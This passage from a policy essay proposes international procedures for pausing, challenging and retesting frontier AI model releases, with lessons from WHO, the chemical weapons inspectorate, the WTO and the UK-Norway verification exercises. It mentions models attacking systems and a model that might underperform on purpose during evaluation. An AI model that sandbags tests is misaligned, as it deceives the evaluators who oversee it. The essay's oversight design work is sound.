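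Faster declarations also do little if governments ignore them. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021) concluded that the January 2020 declaration did not prompt an urgent worldwide response, and called February "a lost month". Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* reported that the panel wanted alert systems to work almost instantly. The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of 'worse' pandemic* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent watchdog, still found that reforms "have not kept pace with rising pandemic risk".

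### Why a pause is easier to review than a permission

A review can correct a mistake only if somebody can still undo it. This depends on whether the emergency decision stopped or allowed a model's release, and on how the developer releases the model.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and often remove its safeguards. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and cannot recall them. OpenAI runs Astra on servers that it or its partners control, so it can cut off users, as Anthropic did in June.

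| Emergency decision | What a review on day 30 can still do |
|---|---|
| Pause a release | Let it go ahead, after a month's delay |
| Allow access through the company's servers | Stop further use, but not reverse attacks already carried out |
| Allow publication of the weights | Prevent almost nothing, because the copies remain |

If an unjustified pause would last 90 days without review, a review that ends it on day 30 avoids two thirds of the delay. If the same body had wrongly allowed a developer to publish its weights, a review on day 30 would avoid almost none of the harm. In a related 1974 argument about building on wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that when one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the other option open has a value of its own, even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

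A pause also hurts the developer and hospitals that could use the model. The US government would object to a pause that stopped an American company while a Chinese one released a similar model. The criteria should therefore apply to any model with the same abilities, wherever its developer is based.

An emergency official should have the power to pause or restrict a release, but never to authorise one. Non-developer states could reasonably give up their say before a release is paused, but not before weights are published.

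Even for pauses, the bargain gives non-developer states less than it first appears to. Reviewing a pause mainly protects the developer, whereas the greater danger to these states is a failure to pause at all. In WHO's record, too, the errors that reviewers found most serious were delays. The procedure should therefore let non-developer states start the process themselves and challenge a refusal to act.

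### A timetable for AI

The first decision could have a limit of 72 hours, based on WHO's deadlines of 24 hours for notification and 48 for consultation. The criteria for an emergency determination could also follow WHO's, requiring that the developer or independent testers cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, that the resulting harm could reach several countries, and that the ordinary procedure would take too long.

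Three events could start the process:

- the developer's home government sends a notice that a model may have crossed a threshold;
- the body's own technical staff find evidence of this;
- five non-developer states from at least two regions request a decision.

The request would need five states, rather than the twenty needed to object to a threshold, because it would block the model's release for only 72 hours. During that time, the body's director would decide whether to pause the model. A single state with a grievance would use a complaints procedure instead.

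| Step | Deadline | If it started at OpenAI's warning | If it started at OpenAI's determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill begins | 0 | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Director decides whether to pause the release | 72 hours | 10 August | 4 September |
| Pause lapses unless the board confirms it | 30 days | 6 September | 1 October |
| Review is due, and a confirmed pause lapses unless the board extends it | 90 days | 5 November | 30 November |

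Without the standstill, a process that started at the determination would have been too late, because OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. A pause that the board refused to confirm would have delayed Astra by three days if the process had started at the warning, and by 28 days if it had started at the determination. Starting at the warning would therefore reward early warnings, as would the notice periods proposed earlier. It would also have given the board five days to study OpenAI's determination before voting.

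On the board of fourteen described earlier, eight votes could confirm a pause. If the director refused to impose one, the states that had asked for it could call a board vote within seven days. The developer could meanwhile offer the model through its own servers, but could not publish the weights. A pause on publishing weights would run for the full 90 days even without confirmation, because weights published after an early lapse could not be recalled.

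By day 90, independent experts would report on what the director knew and whether the evidence met the criteria. The board could then change the criteria or censure or dismiss the director. The panel on Ebola reported 11 months after the declaration it examined, and the panel on COVID-19 took more than 15 months. Reviews that slow can improve the rules for the next emergency but come too late to affect the current one.

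The pause would stop a company in California only if it were enforceable under American law or if large markets refused models released in breach of it. But even an unenforceable declaration could help non-developer states prepare. In *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, Jee (2020), a member of the committee, describes alerting countries with weak health systems as one purpose of a declaration.

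### False alarms

The first Emergency Committee, convened for the H1N1 influenza pandemic in April 2009, met within 48 hours of WHO's decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. The pandemic turned out milder than many had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. If that criticism made WHO more hesitant over Ebola, as the 2015 panel believed, the perceived false alarm contributed to the harm in West Africa five years later.

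False alarms could be common in AI even with good tests. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, two of which have crossed a threshold. If the procedure catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, it will flag an average of 1.8 dangerous models and 1.8 others each year, so half of all pauses would be unjustified.

A lower alert level, which WHO's reviewers twice proposed for disease, would make these mistakes less harmful. The director could warn governments and limit the model to vetted users instead of stopping its release. But other governments might respond to the alert by banning the model, as many responded to Ebola with travel restrictions. The 2015 panel found that such restrictions discourage countries from reporting outbreaks, and a developer that expected bans could similarly decide not to report. Governments joining the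 procedure should therefore agree to justify any restriction that goes further than the director's.

### Dependence on the state that holds the evidence

WHO relies heavily on information from the country where an outbreak begins. Until WHO declares an emergency, it generally needs that country's agreement to share the country's official reports with all other states. An AI director would depend on OpenAI and the US government in much the same way. Either could delay a decision by sending incomplete test results or claiming that the evidence was too secret to share.

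The Regulations offer two partial remedies. The affected state cannot postpone the committee's meeting. If it refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states when the risk is serious enough, a change from "may" made by the 2024 amendments. For AI, a stronger rule would let the director presume that a model had crossed the threshold if the developer did not supply the requested evidence within 48 hours. This would remove the advantage of withholding evidence, but it would not help if the developer supplied misleading results.

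Frontier states could also pressure the director through funding. WHO's budget had fallen by about 21 per cent by May 2026, after the United States announced its withdrawal, according to The Straits Times' *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026). A non-renewable term would at least free the director from needing a frontier state's support for reappointment.

### Emergencies that never end

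WHO declared an international emergency over polio in May 2014, and it was still in force when its emergency committee held its 35th meeting nine years later. Temporary recommendations should have ended at the second Assembly after the declaration, in May 2015, but the Assembly endorsed continuing them. In 2021 it did the same for COVID-19. Standing recommendations could last even longer because the Regulations set no limit on their duration. The Director-General nevertheless chose end dates for those on COVID-19 and mpox, according to ASIL's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*.

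The Assembly's decisions show that a time limit is weak if the body bound by it can extend it, even though keeping the polio measures in place may well have been right, since the virus was still spreading. South Africa's constitution makes later extensions harder to obtain. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless parliament extends it. A simple majority can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60 per cent, and none can exceed three months. On the AI board, eight of the fourteen members could confirm a pause on day 30, and nine would have to agree to extend it on day 90. The extension could last at most 90 days, after which the board would have to use its ordinary procedure to change the threshold.

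South Africa's government got around its rule in March 2020 by declaring a COVID-19 "state of disaster" under a different law, which allowed a minister to extend it month by month. The government kept it in place for just over two years. An AI director could try something similar by declaring a new emergency over the same model on the day the old one expired. The treaty should therefore forbid a second emergency pause on a model unless new evidence has emerged since the first.

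## Complaints, review panels and inspections

The emergency standstill requires a request from five non-developer states, so a state acting alone needs another way to contest a finding. Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot break into hardened systems without human help, and Kenya's advisers notice that the company tried each attack only ten times. If the model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, all ten attempts at an attack will fail about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), so the company's claim could be wrong even if it reported its results honestly.

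Kenya would need the right to complain, enough evidence to get a hearing, someone to authorise an investigation, access for the investigators, a finding and a remedy. Existing procedures have failed at several of these stages.

### The challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its 193 parties an unusually strong right of complaint. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, routinely inspects plants that governments have declared. A challenge inspection can go anywhere in a member's territory, including a military base or an undeclared factory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* and a detailed annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lay down the procedure:

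1. Any party sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council. It names the country, the point of entry, the type of site and the rule that the country may have broken, with the information behind the concern.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. That takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and neither the requesting nor the accused state may take part.
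3. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The team may not include nationals of either state.
4. The inspectors and the accused state negotiate the boundary of the site. If they cannot agree, the accused state's version applies, but it must contain the whole area in the request. The inspectors must get inside within 108 hours of arriving in the country.
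5. They then have 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more. Under managed access, it may cover equipment, log off computers or let the inspectors pick only a sample of buildings. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern another way.
6. A preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the team's return, and a final one within 30 days of the inspection. The Council considers whether the accused state broke the rules and whether the requesting state abused its right. A state that did may have to pay.

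The procedure takes at most eight and a half days from the 12-hour notice to the end of the inspection. If a similar procedure for AI had begun on 7 August 2026, the day OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra, a preliminary report could have arrived around 20 August, two weeks before the release.

The voting rule strongly favours the requesting state. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the record of a workshop of 28 experts, points out that the 31 votes needed to block an inspection are a share of all members, so an absence helps the inspection go ahead. If both states in the dispute sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them don't vote to block it.

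### Why nobody has requested one

By July 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any state requested the Convention's other special procedure, an investigation of alleged use. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, an Indian think tank's account of the first sixteen years, attributes the lack of challenge inspections to mutual trust between members, though these accusations suggest that trust was limited.

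The need to protect intelligence sources is a more convincing explanation. Tucker suggested that Washington may not have wanted to disclose how it knew about Iran. The treaty requires only a "concern", so a request can leave out secret sources, but vague information makes it harder for inspectors to know where to look. The workshop concluded that anything shown to the Council also goes to dozens of governments and will probably leak.

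Governments also fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return, or that an inspection will find nothing and the accused state will present this as proof of innocence. On the second risk, Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, replies that a state may request another inspection whenever it has grounds to. The paper also describes a dispute over whether a state must try consultation before requesting an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must exhaust every other procedure first. The EU disagrees, noting that negotiators weakened the text from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible".

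Challenge inspections have become harder to use the longer states have gone without them. Participants in the 2002 workshop thought that one or two a year would be healthy, because a request would then seem less like an accusation. After almost three decades without one, the first would be a major diplomatic event.

In April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, France and Britain launched air strikes on three sites instead of requesting inspections. They fired 76 missiles at one of the sites, a research centre in Barzah. OPCW inspectors had been there the previous November and seen nothing inconsistent with the Convention. Greengarden argues that if the governments had enough intelligence to target the building, they had enough to request its inspection. His legal case is strong, but his practical case is weaker, because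 in early 2017 Syria had cited security to delay an earlier visit to Barzah until more than five weeks after the first notice.

### The softer procedures

The OPCW has relied on improvised missions. In 2014 it created a Fact-Finding Mission for Syria, which takes samples and interviews witnesses but does not identify who carried out an attack. It has also sent teams to countries including Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia and Ukraine. In October 2025 the OPCW reminded members that its staff cannot open an investigation unless a government requests one (OPCW, 2025).

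The OPCW's longest effort was a set of talks about Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. According to OPCW (2026), staff spent more than 11 years trying to clear up gaps and inconsistencies, and kept reporting that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete. President Assad's government fell in December 2024. According to SNHR, a Syrian human-rights group, inspectors have since March 2025 obtained documents they couldn't get for over a decade and found undeclared munitions and facilities.

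The talks kept the doubt on record, which made it harder for Syria to claim that it had complied, but they did not settle the matter while the government hiding the weapons remained in power. If an AI developer answered questions as slowly as Syria did, it would replace the disputed model many times during the talks.

### Reverse consensus at the WTO

Trade law makes a complaint even harder to stop. Before 1995, governments needed a consensus to send a trade dispute to a panel, so the accused government could block the case against it. WTO members now set up a panel unless there is a consensus against doing so, and the complainant can prevent that consensus by itself. The same rule applies to adopting the panel's ruling and authorising trade sanctions against a government that ignores it.

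A challenge inspection, by contrast, can go ahead only if enough Council members, up to eleven, decline to vote to stop it. The extra filter makes sense because inspectors in a weapons laboratory could learn sensitive information, which can't be undone, while a weak trade complaint mostly wastes lawyers' time.

The WTO's reverse consensus rule does not cover the appointment of judges to its Appellate Body, which still takes an ordinary consensus. The United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear new appeals. A ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so when Indonesia lost a case to the EU over nickel exports, its appeal in December 2022 put the ruling on hold even though there were no judges to hear it. An AI treaty would therefore need a way to keep its list of testers filled when governments cannot agree on appointments, such as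 letting members stay until their successors take over.

### Complaints from affected people

A government that depends on American aid or cloud services may not complain, even if its hospitals are at risk. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, writes that companies increasingly deploy AI across borders "with no accountability to the populations they affect". His examples include cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose patients whose skin tones were missing from the training data. The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993 to let affected people complain for themselves.

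Two or more people can complain that a project the Bank finances has harmed them, or is likely to, because the Bank broke its own policies. The Bank's managers respond, and the three-member Panel recommends whether to investigate. The board normally approves that recommendation without debating the merits. After an investigation, the managers propose a plan and the board decides what to do.

In October 1994 people in Nepal complained to the World Bank's Inspection Panel about the planned Arun III dam. This was the Panel's first case, and its investigation led the Bank to withdraw from the project in August 1995. The Panel has less influence when a borrower can pay for a project itself. It found serious breaches of Bank policy in a plan to resettle about 58,000 farmers in Qinghai, in western China, on land that Tibetans and Mongolians used, but in 2000 China gave up the Bank's money and said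 it would fund the work itself.

In its first thirty years the Panel received more than 160 complaints and investigated roughly a quarter of them. It judges the Bank's conduct, not the borrower's, and cannot order compensation or halt a project. A similar panel for AI could examine whether an international body had followed its own testing rules. A group of Kenyan hospitals could complain that the body had accepted ten test attempts where its rules required a hundred, even if their government preferred to say nothing. Judging by Arun III, the panel might take most of a year to answer. That would be too slow to affect the model's release, but the findings could correct how the body tests the next model.

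### When the accused state refuses

The IAEA can ask for a special inspection without waiting for a complaint. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The agency's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste sites.

In February 1993 Director General Hans Blix asked to inspect both sites, and North Korea refused. The Board of Governors looked at the American photographs and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the UN Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

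North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for two power reactors and fuel oil. The deal postponed the inspection until much of the reactor project was complete, and the project never got that far. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Blix's request forced a decision within two months and helped lead to a freeze that lasted about eight years. But because North Korea refused, the factual question of how much plutonium it had made became a negotiation over what it would accept in return for stopping. If a frontier state refused to let anyone retest a model, the board could be drawn into similar bargaining unless the treaty had already set the consequence of refusal.

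### The EU's qualified alert

The closest mechanism in force for AI is the qualified alert under the EU's AI Act. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can vote by simple majority to send an alert to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the European Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures from the developer. Panel members may carry out the evaluation.

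The expert panel's alerts solve two of the problems with challenge inspections. The experts take no instructions from governments, so an alert is less likely to look like one state accusing another. They can also use published research, which reveals no intelligence sources. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert. Before issuing one, the panel can ask the AI Office to demand documents if a third of its members support the request, but the Office may refuse.

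The panel also started late. According to Bertuzzi (2025), the Commission planned in July 2025 to rely on alerts for a year, until its full powers over these models began in August 2026. But it appointed the experts only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could have issued an alert for ten of those twelve months.

There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert since then, including over Astra. The procedure is still untested, but six months is too short a time to compare its lack of use with that of challenge inspections. It also gives states outside the EU no formal way to prompt an alert. An evaluator in Nairobi could send the panel evidence, but the panel would not have to respond. At least 80 per cent of its experts must come from the EU and its partners in the European Free Trade Association.

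### A complaint that leads to a repeat test

For AI, any member state could file a complaint about a specific finding on a specific model, and the complaint could lead to a new evaluation by a neutral tester. Developers would therefore have to publish findings that a model is *below* a threshold, with the number of attempts and the test conditions. Otherwise a state with no frontier developers, such as Kenya, would not learn that a finding was based on only ten attempts.

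The complaint would have to identify at least one of three things:

- a flaw in the test, such as too few attempts or safeguards left switched on;
- a later result from outside the company that contradicts the finding;
- an incident in which the model did what the company said it could not do.

A developer's own report could supply the first of these, so a state would not need to spy to get it. A complaint that the agreed test is too easy would be an objection to the rule itself, so it would belong in the procedure for revising thresholds.

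| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The state files its complaint, and the secretariat checks that it meets the conditions |
| 2 | The board's last chance to stop the complaint, by 11 of 14 votes |
| 4 | The tester gets access to the version that the developer evaluated |
| 14 | Testing ends |
| 17 | The tester reports its finding, and the developer can reply |
| 21 | The board decides the consequences |

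The complainant and the developer's home state could not vote on whether to stop the complaint. If both sat on the board, the complaint would proceed if at least two of the other twelve members refused to stop it.

The secretariat would choose the tester by lot from a standing list of institutes, excluding any in the complainant's or developer's country and any that the developer paid. The tester would rerun the original evaluation with the flaw corrected. It would need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, if attempts are independent (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). At the UK institute's cost per employee, six people working for two weeks would cost about £150,000, plus computing.

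Few institutes could do this. The UK's is the strongest candidate, but it relies on voluntary access, so it may be reluctant to contradict American companies. An institute funded jointly by non-developer states would have a different bias, since its members might want stricter findings. Publishing each tester's record, including how often it overturned a developer's finding, would at least make any pattern of bias visible.

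Twenty-one days is too long to delay a release every time one state objects, so the developer could offer the model through its own servers while testing continued, unless five states obtained an emergency standstill. It could not publish the weights until the board had decided. If the tester found that the model had crossed the threshold, its finding would replace the developer's, and the developer would have to put the required safeguards in place at once. The board could restrict access until it did.

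If the developer or its government refused access, the board would presume that the model had crossed the threshold, as the director could in an emergency. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds, and the United States would probably want the same exception for AI. It could still refuse, but the developer would then automatically face the restrictions in every participating market, whereas North Korea faced no automatic penalty when it refused inspections in 1993.

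### What the complainant learns, and how to filter complaints

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state that requests an inspection send an observer, if the accused state agrees. During a British practice inspection, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts confined him to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse them of hiding something. The investigation of an AI complaint should not include an observer from the complaining government. Instead, a person from a third state could check, without seeing the model's output, that the tester ran the agreed number of attempts with the safeguards off.

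The complainant and the board would get the same short report. It would give:

- the number of attempts and successes;
- the general type of system attacked;
- how much access the developer allowed;
- any protective steps that governments should take.

It would leave out the prompts, the flaws the model exploited and the code it wrote. Detailed records would stay with the tester, much as the OPCW keeps the sensitive parts of an inspection report in The Hague.

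The report would also have to state what the test could have missed, so that a developer could not present a negative result as proof of safety. Fifty-nine failures in a row make a success rate above 5 per cent unlikely, but a rate of 1 per cent would produce the same run of failures more than half the time. At that rate, a criminal group able to make a thousand attempts could expect about ten successes.

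These limits on information are the main protection against espionage. A rival government that complained to learn about a model would get only a few figures and could not choose who did the testing. It could still use a complaint to delay the publication of weights, so all complaints about one version of a model should lead to a single retest, and a second retest should require new evidence. If the board found that a state had complained in bad faith, the state would pay for the test and lose its right to complain for a year. A state that complained in good faith but was wrong should pay nothing, because a £150,000 bill would deter the poorest members first.

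Too few complaints may be the harder problem. Governments could stay silent for fear of retaliation, and the right to complain could then become unusable through lack of use, as it has under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The secretariat could reduce that risk by repeating two randomly chosen evaluations every year, whether or not anyone had complained. Developers and testers would then get used to the procedure, and repeating an evaluation at the request of a state such as Kenya would look less like an accusation.

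## Taking part when the details are hazardous

The short report proposed for complaints leaves out the attacks a model devised, because readers could copy them. An AI board would face the same problem in its ordinary decisions. Before fourteen governments can judge whether GPT-6 Astra can break out of a browser, somebody has to look at how it did so, and the number of people who need to look depends on the decision.

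### What each part of a decision gives away

| Part of the decision | Danger in publishing it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm level and the reasons for choosing it | Almost none | Everyone |
| Scores, number of attempts, general type of target | Usually low, though they tell criminals which model is worth stealing | Everyone |
| Test questions | Developers could train on them, and some biology questions show which steps matter | Testers and a secretariat |
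| The model's outputs, such as working attack code | Direct help to an attacker | Testers and a few cleared representatives |
| Ways around the safeguards | Anyone with access to the model could use them | Testers and a few cleared representatives |

Setting a threshold mostly requires the information in the first two rows. Whether a model that succeeds in 5 per cent of its attacks is too dangerous to release depends on how much risk hospitals should bear, and Kenya's delegate can argue about that in public. Biology is a partial exception, because a board choosing a test may have to discuss which steps in making a pathogen are hardest.

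Determining whether a model has crossed a threshold usually takes more information than the developer publishes. OpenAI published Astra's scores and the types of system it broke into, but not the attack code. A foreign government could read the company's conclusions, but could not check whether the testers had given Astra hints or whether the browser was set up as in ordinary use. Checking either would require the full test record.

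Attack code loses most of its value once users have installed the fix, so secrecy over software flaws could end after a set period, such as 90 days from the fix's release. A recipe for a more contagious virus, however, stays dangerous for decades.

### The H5N1 papers

Experts can disagree about what is too hazardous to publish. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government had helped pay for the work and asked its biosecurity advisory board to review both papers. That December the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

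The World Health Organization convened 22 people in Geneva the following February, and most of them favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They objected to a shortened version partly because nobody had a workable way to get the missing details to the health officials who needed them.

The two panels had different members. The Geneva meeting included people from countries that had supplied viruses, while the American board advised only the US government. Fouchier's team had started from an Indonesian virus. Indonesia had stopped sharing samples in 2007 because it feared that poorer countries would supply viruses and get little back. But the Geneva group also included Fouchier and Kawaoka, who wanted to publish.

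In March 2012 the American board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by June. The Dutch government had meanwhile required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

An AI board could expect similar disputes over what counts as hazardous, so non-developer states should have a say in the classification. The board would also need to have its channel for sharing restricted details working before the first case.

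### Cleared representatives

The simplest arrangement gives each board member a security clearance. She sees everything and tells her government only how she voted, or only whether she thinks the model has crossed the threshold.

Its main advantage is that few people learn the details. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is about 3 per cent if fourteen members and fourteen alternates know the secret, and about 44 per cent if three officials in each of 193 governments know it.

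Britain has used cleared reviewers to examine a foreign company's technology. From 2010, British staff with high-level clearances studied source code from the Chinese company Huawei at a centre in Banbury that Huawei paid for. The centre's oversight board, led by a British cybersecurity official, published yearly reports. In March 2019 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" about the equipment's security. It described the weaknesses in general terms, so the public learned that the equipment was badly made without learning how to attack it. Huawei accepted the arrangement because it wanted to sell in Britain, and few non-developer states have a market that size.

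Representatives would also need clearance in advance. If the United States vetted each one only when a case arose, vetting alone could take longer than the 27 days the Astra case took. It could also reject anyone it found inconvenient. A standing list of cleared people, with a limited number of refusals for each frontier state, would reduce both problems.

### Tiers and a neutral secretariat

The OPCW, whose inspectors visit chemical plants, holds industrial and military secrets supplied by its members. The policy in OPCW (2017) sorts them into three levels, Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected, according to how much damage disclosure would do. The state that supplies the information chooses the level. Staff sign secrecy agreements, and the organisation must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. Inspectors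 may read the most sensitive papers, such as diagrams of a production process, only at the plant.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* entitles every member to the data it needs to be assured that others are complying, including other members' yearly declarations, so governments do not have to rely entirely on the secretariat's word. A state may not use classification to hide a violation or to block information that the treaty requires the OPCW to share.

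An AI secretariat could work in much the same way, holding the full test record and giving each government a summary. This would suit a small state that trusts an international body more than it trusts OpenAI. But the 30-day notice would be too slow, and if the supplier chose the level, a developer could classify an embarrassing score as a dangerous one.

The best-known breach of the OPCW's confidentiality rules followed its investigation of the 2018 chlorine attack in Douma, Syria. In May 2019 a website published an internal assessment suggesting that someone had probably placed the gas cylinders by hand rather than dropped them from an aircraft. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that one former inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected material. He had falsely told them that the OPCW had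 officially engaged them. A second former inspector had kept discussing secret details with staff after leaving. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people but lacked the evidence to find that either man had passed the document to the website.

The two sides described the leak very differently. The OPCW's Director-General, quoted in Daily Herald (2020), said the men "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". One of them, Brendan Whelan, accuses the organisation of a cover-up and writes in Whelan (2026) that an international tribunal ordered it to reverse its sanction against him. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026) explains that the judges awarded him €20,000 because the OPCW had not followed due process, and that the case did not concern whether his claims about Douma were true. In January 2023, a separate OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force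 helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

Whatever one thinks of the two inspectors, secrecy made the dispute harder to settle, because outsiders could read the leaked document but not all the evidence against it. An AI secretariat should let its testers record dissents and let cleared representatives read them before voting. Testers who disagree with a finding would then have an alternative to publishing their objections online.

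### Pass or fail: the UK-Norway exercises

Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it get any. Yet from 2007 the two countries worked out how Norwegian inspectors might check that Britain had dismantled a warhead. It was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and one without them had tried to work together on such checks, according to the two countries' paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010).

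Britain and Norway began by swapping roles, so that no British secret was at stake. Norway played "Torland", which had ten bombs left and was dismantling one. Britain played "Luvania", which had none and sent the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium. After a preliminary visit in December 2008, the inspectors followed the mock bomb through several days of dismantlement in Norway in June 2009.

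The two countries had jointly designed a device called an information barrier to tell the inspectors what was in a sealed container. It worked in four steps:

1. A detector measured the gamma rays coming from the container.
2. A computer compared their energies with those of the material the host had declared.
3. A green light came on if they matched, and a red one if the material was missing or there was too little of it.
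4. The device deleted the measurements.

Both sides had to trust the device, since a coloured light is easy to fake. They built it from ordinary commercial parts, and the design let inspectors ask the host to swap a part so they could take the original away to examine.

The inspectors could check rooms for hidden radioactive material, read censored records and seal doors and containers. They mixed glitter into the glue on the seals and compared photographs of its random pattern, which nobody could reproduce, to detect tampering. A few of them saw the bomb's outer casing.

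The host kept the remaining details from the inspectors by covering sensitive equipment and marking off forbidden areas. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches, and the host reviewed their notes. The host's staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The host also had to consider what individually harmless answers might reveal together. Even a device that only answers yes or no can reveal a secret if inspectors can keep choosing new questions. Each answer can halve the range of possible values for a measurement, so ten answers could narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size.

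The light was green all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the object had gone through the declared process, and the host was satisfied that its secrets were safe. But the inspectors' checks could not prove that the object was a bomb of the declared type in the first place. Norway and Britain called this the "initialization problem" and did not solve it.

The next exercise, in December 2010, went worse. Britain hosted this time, at its Atomic Weapons Establishment, and the hosts had instructions to put security first and help only when asked. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the Norwegians received no building plans, and vague wording left them unsure what the building was for. They could not identify the routes by which someone might remove material, and they left without a workable inspection plan. An information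 barrier is little use if inspectors don't know enough about the site to rule out cheating.

The two countries later distinguished trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Hosts and inspectors had grown friendlier as they worked, and the 2015 paper warned that a team may mistake such friendliness for confidence in the process. An AI evaluator who works with the same company every month could make the same mistake.

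By 2014 the device could check real plutonium in a laboratory, but it was still a research tool, and no inspector had used it on a British warhead. The exercises therefore prove little about influence over a real decision. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a partnership of 25 countries has since run similar exercises. Participants in one judged that multilateral monitoring should be possible, though hard problems remained (IPNDV).

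### Testing a model without seeing it

Pass-or-fail testing suits some AI dangers better than others. To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, the tester can hide a random code inside a protected system. If the model returns the code, it has broken in, and the board can learn this without reading the attack. Biology has no equivalent test, and a virologist may have to read the model's instructions to judge whether they would work.

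The developer and the tester also have secrets to keep from each other. OpenAI wants to protect Astra's weights, and a tester wants to keep the developer from training on its questions. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data so that even the machine's owner can't read it, could hold both the weights and the questions and release only the agreed result. OpenMined, a non-profit, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using a small public model as a stand-in.

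Enclaves are not yet secure enough for a treaty to rely on. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secrets from several manufacturers' enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer would have if it ran the test in its own data centre. A neutral site would protect the questions better, but the developer would have to send its weights there.

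AI also has a version of the initialization problem, because a developer could submit a weaker model than the one it plans to release. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's file, would expose a later substitution, because changing the file changes the hash. But it could not rule out that the company has a stronger model elsewhere, or that the submitted model performed below its ability during the test. Huawei's reviewers had the same difficulty in 2019, when they still could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

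Outside testers still mostly depend on direct access that the company grants. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September 2025 that they had given government testers versions of their systems with safeguards removed. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published that July, asks developers to give outside evaluators free access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, but this access is for monitoring after release, which would be too late to inform a determination.

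### When the host state withdraws access

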